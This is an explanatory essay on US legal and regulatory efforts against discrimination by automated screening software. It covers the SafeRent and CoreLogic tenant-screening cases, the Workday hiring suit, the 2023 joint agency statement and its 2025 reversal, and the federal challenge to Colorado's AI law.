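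One question was whether the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening companies. The Act makes it illegal, because of race, to refuse to rent a home or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The government argued that this wording prohibits those acts no matter who commits them. Courts had already applied the Act to lenders, insurers and appraisers, none of whom rent out homes. According to Louis, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because its secret formula determined who passed.

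The other issue was how much a plaintiff must allege to begin a disparate-impact claim. SafeRent and Metropolitan wanted Louis to allege facts showing that the score was "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary", a phrase from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act. The government replied that the phrase describes the kind of policy the law is meant to remove and is not an additional pleading requirement. Otherwise, it argued, plaintiffs would have to identify a less discriminatory alternative before the company had said what purpose its policy served.

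The defendants also wanted statistics on the score's own results and more detail on whether credit history, rather than some other factor, caused any disparity. The government accepted that Louis had to allege a causal link, but said general statistics on credit and vouchers were enough at this stage. This mattered because only SafeRent had the formula and the results, and plaintiffs normally cannot demand a company's records until their case survives a motion to dismiss.

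Kelley agreed on both questions in July 2023. She reasoned that if low credit scores make rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower scores, a policy that relies on credit will predictably reject more of them. She declined to penalise Louis for not knowing weights that SafeRent kept secret. She also found it irrelevant that SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind the credit gap, since it had chosen to rely on them. Kelley let Massachusetts discrimination claims go ahead, but dismissed a claim of unfair business practices because nothing in the complaint suggested that SafeRent's conduct was egregious.

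The Justice Department's own case page, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, describes only a statement of interest, though some websites list the department as a party. It is hard to tell how much the brief mattered, but it probably did not change the result. Kelley mentioned it only in passing, and Louis's lawyers had made the main arguments themselves. One of her footnotes does make much the same point as one of the government's, that the 2015 decision followed a trial and so was not about what a complaint must contain. Kelley and the government also both relied on a 2019 ruling in Connecticut that had already refused to exempt a screening company. The brief may have reassured her, especially as it came partly from HUD, which writes the Act's regulations.

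The court approved SafeRent's settlement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million without admitting fault. For five years it generally may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants who use vouchers. An outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score for these applicants before SafeRent introduces it. Landlords can still see applicants' background information and reject them because of it. The settlement did little for Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers, because the plaintiffs had brought their race claims only on behalf of voucher holders. No judge decided whether the score had an unjustified disparate impact.

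### The CoreLogic appeal

The Connecticut case behind that 2019 ruling, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, went to trial, and the screening company won. It was the same company as in the Louis case, SafeRent, formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records.

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo severely disabled. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen, applied for him to move into her apartment complex so that she could care for him. The screening tool CrimSAFE reported "Record(s) Found" to the property manager, who could not see the details and rejected him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge that a Pennsylvania court later withdrew. More than a year passed before the landlord let Arroyo move in.

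The trial judge held on 20 July 2023, six days before Kelley's ruling, that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because landlords controlled the decision. That November, Clarke's division supported the Arroyos' appeal with the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed as an outsider to the case. The brief argued that control over the final decision was relevant, but that the judge should have asked whether CoreLogic's practices caused, or predictably would cause, a racial disparity in who got housing.

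The government compared screening companies to home insurers. A bank will not lend on an uninsured house, so an insurer that refuses a buyer can make the house unavailable even though the bank makes the final decision. In the same way, landlords increasingly expected a clean screening report. The court could look at how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's recommendations and at CoreLogic's advertising, which said the product relieved staff "from the burden of interpreting criminal search results". The comparison is weak in one respect, because CrimSAFE applied filters that the landlord had chosen, while an insurer applies its own standards.

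In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted the government's reading of who can be liable under the Fair Housing Act in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The court said that the Act excludes no class of defendant and that the trial judge should not have treated coverage as a separate requirement. But CoreLogic still won because the court required a direct link between a company's conduct and the loss of housing, and held that a foreseeable effect is not enough. Here the landlord had come between the two by choosing which records counted, hiding the details from its on-site staff and rejecting Arroyo.

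The two products differ in ways that could matter in later cases:

| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| What the landlord sets | The lowest acceptable score | Which offences count, how serious and how old |
| What the company sets | The formula and its weights | The 36 offence categories and the range of options |
| What the landlord can see | The score and decision, but not the formula | The full criminal record, unless it turns this off |
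| Outcome | Claims survived dismissal, then a settlement | Company won at trial and on appeal |

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left open whether a company might be liable if the landlord were a "mere conduit" for the company's policies. A secret score that a landlord says it cannot override is much closer to that description than CrimSAFE was. But a court could point out that the landlord chose the cut-off and decided to treat the result as final.

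The decision gives screening companies a fairly easy defence, which is to leave the settings to the customer and remind it to check each record, as CrimSAFE's default message did. Tenants can still sue the landlord, and the court noted that the Act can cover rejections based on criminal records. But Arroyo's landlord had told a state agency that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

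Fair-housing groups will also find it harder to bring these cases themselves. The court held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, because the money it spent investigating CoreLogic and educating the public did not count as a direct injury. The court relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that came after Kelley had let a Massachusetts community agency sue SafeRent. That agency might still be able to sue today, since it helps tenants find apartments and said that the screening made this work harder.

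### Workday and the vendors of hiring software

The best-known private suit over hiring software raises a similar question about vendors under employment statutes. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on Workday's software. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Unlike the Fair Housing Act, the employment statutes list who can be sued, so Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

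The EEOC supported his legal theories in a brief in April 2024, and that July the federal court in northern California refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join his age-discrimination claims. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications. Many people apply for more than one job, but the National Law Review reported that the group could still number in the hundreds of millions.

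As of March 2026, the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday could argue, as CoreLogic did, that its customers choose the settings and make the decisions, but the Second Circuit's ruling concerns a different law and does not bind a court in California. Mobley's case will depend heavily on how often the software rejects applicants by itself. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have extended liability to AI vendors as agents of the employers that use their tools.

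## The joint agency statement of 2023 and its reversal from 2025

By the spring of 2023 Clarke's division was arguing in the SafeRent case that a 1968 housing law covered tenant-screening software, and other agencies were making similar arguments about loans and jobs. On 25 April the agencies made these arguments in a joint statement signed by Clarke; Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Charlotte Burrows, chair of the EEOC; and Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

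### What the four agencies said

In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues set out each agency's powers. The CFPB writes and enforces rules for lenders and other financial companies, and the EEOC handles discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, and had already made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. Clarke's division enforces discrimination law in housing, lending, education, voting, criminal justice and part of employment. The statement gives the SafeRent brief, filed that January, as the example of the division's work.

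The agencies defined automated systems so broadly that a spreadsheet ranking job applicants by years of experience would be covered. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, approved of the definition in *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023) because it replaced marketing terms such as AI. The definition also left companies little room to argue that their product was too simple to be covered.

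The signatories traced discrimination by these systems to their data, their opacity, and how they are designed and used. Data can leave a group out, contain errors or record past discrimination, as Clarke had argued in 2021. A system can also use facts that correlate with race. A design fails when developers misjudge how customers will use the product. Mary Louis's complaint about the SafeRent Score fits this description, since a tenant's credit history is a poor guide to whether the rent will be paid when a housing agency pays most of it.

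Opacity hides discrimination more than it causes it, because a model that anyone can read may be just as biased as a secret one. One practical answer was the CFPB's channel for engineers and data scientists to report discrimination by the systems they worked on.

At the launch, Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Clarke called it "an all hands on deck moment" and promised to hold companies accountable if they failed to address discriminatory outcomes. Her emphasis on outcomes pointed to disparate impact, though that term does not appear in the statement. The agencies noted that the statement created no rights or obligations, was not enforceable, and was not advice on how to comply with the law.

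### What the warning was worth

Lawyers found little new in the statement. One commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, pointed out that all four agencies had raised these concerns before. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) described a focused effort by agencies examining similar problems. All of the statement's examples came from the agencies' earlier work. In its May 2022 circular, for instance, the CFPB had already told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining why they refused credit.

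The better argument for the statement is that companies often sell one product in several markets. A vendor might offer a similar score to landlords, lenders and employers, who answer to different agencies under different laws. From April 2023, such a vendor had been warned that any of those agencies might take an interest. A warning also takes little effort to issue, and it can reach a company before it releases a product, which is when Clarke had said that intervention mattered most. There seems to be no good evidence on how many companies changed anything as a result. The warning also depended on companies expecting the agencies to act on it, and a new administration could end that expectation without changing the text.

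### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 meetings

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Attorney General to have Clarke convene the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days to discuss how they could use their powers against discrimination by automated systems (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave Clarke's division no new power to sue. It gave HUD 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing ads, and the Labor Department a year to issue guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring.

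Clarke held the first meeting in January 2024, within the deadline. Burrows and Chopra attended, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and Clarke described the work of her division's AI working group. At the second meeting, on 3 April, the department's chief AI officer explained a new White House requirement that agencies check their own systems for risks, including discrimination.

The next day, the Justice Department announced that the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor had joined the statement, along with the consumer-protection branch of its own Civil Division. Clarke called this "a whole-of-government approach".

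The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) repeated the original's disclaimer but described more agency action. The FTC had banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance. HUD had warned landlords to avoid screening companies whose algorithms made the decision for them. The new signatories had a different kind of leverage, because Education and Health can attach conditions to federal money and Labor can attach them to federal contracts. The agencies now named disparate impact when describing the EEOC's guidance on hiring software.

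The U.S. Department of Justice reported that by the third meeting, in July, agencies had finished everything due within 180 days. Most of this work was guidance, including HUD's guidance on screening and advertising. The main exception was a binding health rule that requires hospitals and others it covers to identify and reduce discrimination when they use software to help decide patients' care.

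Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Led by DOJ, Federal Agencies Convene to Coordinate Safeguarding Civil Rights*, report that the fourth meeting took place on 9 October. Clarke's division had by then hired a chief technologist, Laura Edelson, to expand its capacity for AI cases, and Edelson and other agency technologists discussed how audits can detect bias. Her appointment may have been the most useful of the year, since the division could not test a company's model without people who understood it, but she had only about three months before the administration changed. Some of the other achievements the Justice Department listed, such as an FTC report on how social media companies track their users, had little to do with discrimination by software.

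### The reversal

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). All four original signatories of the joint statement had left their posts by early February.

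The revocation ended the division's coordinating role but did not cancel the joint statement, which predated the order by six months. No agency appears to have formally withdrawn the statement. The Justice Department has archived its announcement of the 2024 expansion, with a warning that the information may be outdated. The CFPB's launch announcement has no withdrawal notice. An outside archive holds a copy of the EEOC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), but it is unclear whether the EEOC has taken down its own copy. A formal withdrawal would make little legal difference, because the statement never had any legal force.

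Trump's order of 23 April 2025 mattered far more. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), published in the Federal Register, declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies were to give low priority to enforcing any law, including Title VII, to the extent that it allows disparate-impact claims. They had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review court judgments already in force. Trump gave direct instructions to the EEOC, the CFPB and the FTC, whereas Biden had only encouraged independent regulators to join in his AI work.

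The EEOC, which had already taken down its guidance on hiring software, told staff in September 2025 to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. Workers who had filed them could still sue, but without the help of the agency's investigators. In November, the CFPB moved to remove disparate-impact claims from its credit regulation, and in January 2026 HUD moved to delete its regulation on such claims in housing. The credit change is probably more serious, because a Supreme Court ruling protects disparate-impact claims in housing and none does in credit.

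Clarke's former division took the reversal furthest with Title VI, where disparate-impact liability rested on regulations alone. Since 1966, Justice Department regulations had barred recipients of its funding from using methods that have a discriminatory effect. The department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed that ban on 10 December 2025. The department skipped the usual public comment period, relying on an exception for rules about grants. Brian Willett, a lawyer at Saul Ewing, called the lack of public comment notable for a change with such sweeping effects (Willett, in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*).

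Many police departments receive Justice Department grants, so the old regulation could have reached predictive policing and facial recognition, two of the tools Clarke had worried about in 2021. But the department described its own enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its grant recipients from 2020 to 2024, and it does not track how many involved only disparate impact. The repeal therefore did more to prevent future enforcement than to end existing work. Nobody else could take over when the government stopped, because only the government could enforce these regulations.

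### The argument over racial balancing

The administration's main objection is that impact liability causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Justice Department argued that a neutral rule can produce a racial gap without anyone noticing, so an organisation that wants to avoid liability must sort people by race to look for gaps. If it finds one, it is under pressure to change the result by treating racial groups differently, which the Constitution forbids governments to do.

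Trying to avoid disparate-impact liability can lead an organization to make decisions based on race. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which White candidates did much better than Black ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself intentional discrimination. Meta's Variance Reduction System is a milder example, since the company had to estimate users' race to change who saw housing ads. Disparate-impact liability also imposes costs on companies that have done nothing wrong, such as a bank that has to pay experts to defend an accurate lending model.

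But Trump's order overstates the point when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Proving a gap in outcomes is only the first step of a disparate-impact claim, and companies can win, as CoreLogic did. The stronger complaint is that lawsuits are so expensive that some companies settle or adjust their numbers even when they would probably win.

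The case for impact liability is particularly strong for software. A hiring model like the one in Clarke's 2021 keynote can reject qualified Black applicants more often than equally qualified White ones without anyone intending it. A plaintiff would then have no claim for disparate treatment, which requires intent, even with access to all of the company's emails.

The Justice Department considered the argument that looking at effects can expose subtle intentional discrimination. It replied that plaintiffs can still use statistics as evidence of intent. That helps when a manager is hiding a motive, but it does little when there is no motive to find. Requiring proof of intent also discourages companies from testing their software, because a company that finds a large gap and keeps using the software has created evidence that it knew, which it could have avoided by not testing.

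Some cases would still be possible without disparate-impact claims. The button that let landlords hide ads from women was plainly intentional, and disability law separately bans tests that screen out disabled people. But for most other opaque software, intent would be very hard to prove.

The two sides are closest on how a company should fix a problem. If two models predict job performance equally well and one rejects fewer Black applicants, the company can use that one for everybody without looking at any applicant's race. This is much less like racial balancing than adding points to some people's scores, a practice Congress banned in employment in 1991. The administration might still object that the company picked the model because of its racial effects, and the legal dispute may well come down to whether that makes the choice discriminatory. The New Haven case does not settle this, because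 the city had discarded the results of people who had already taken the exam.

### What an executive order cannot change

A president can tell federal agencies which cases to bring, and agencies can rewrite their own regulations if they follow the proper procedure. Neither can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Trump's order itself has to be carried out "consistent with applicable law". How much of the impact theory survives therefore depends on where it came from:

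| Area | Source of impact claims | Who can still bring one |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | Applicants and workers |
| Housing | The Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the Fair Housing Act, in *Inclusive Communities* | Tenants, buyers and some organisations |
| Credit | Regulations and lower-court rulings | Borrowers, though courts may reject the theory |
| Programmes with Justice Department funding | Regulations under Title VI, now repealed | Nobody under Title VI |

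Private suits only partly replace government ones. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before it decides whether to sue, but private plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get a defendant's records, as in the SafeRent case. A later president could, however, restore the old enforcement priorities with another order.

### Colorado and the state laws

An executive order also cannot override state law, so the administration has had to challenge it in other ways. Trump's April 2025 order directed the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law or the Constitution might override state disparate-impact rules. Colorado's AI law was the first the administration targeted.

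In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI. It required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions. Federal law did not require companies to check their software in advance, and Colorado's law came close to doing so. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that it violated free speech.

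Clarke's former division, now under Harmeet Dhillon, joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April. It was the first time the Justice Department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Dhillon said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal" (Justice Department (2026)). The division was now arguing that a state could not make companies prevent discriminatory outcomes, three years after it had promised to act against companies that ignored them.

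The government makes two main arguments in its complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes. The first is the balancing argument, that companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability. The second concerns the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The second looks stronger, because the exemption openly allowed some differences in treatment, whereas a duty of reasonable care does not obviously require any.

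Colorado changed the law before a judge could rule on it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as a set of rules on transparency, documentation and consumer rights that apply when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone.

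The new law does address two problems from the earlier cases. Rejected applicants often never learned that software was involved, and the law's transparency requirements should help with that. Vendors and their customers also tended to blame each other. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, so a vendor could no longer use its contract to pass that cost to a landlord or employer.

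The change did not end federal opposition. In July the administration published a proposal against state AI laws that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Business groups also have objections. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state for at least a year to comply after it publishes the final rules. Colorado had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations" (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

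Companies may get more time anyway. In April the court approved an agreement that stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing either the 2024 law or its replacement while xAI prepares its challenge. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general can never pursue violations that occur before the court decides that request or within 14 days afterward, so companies could ignore the new law for its first weeks or months without risking a state penalty. The court had not ruled by mid-November 2026. The agreement does not affect California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January.
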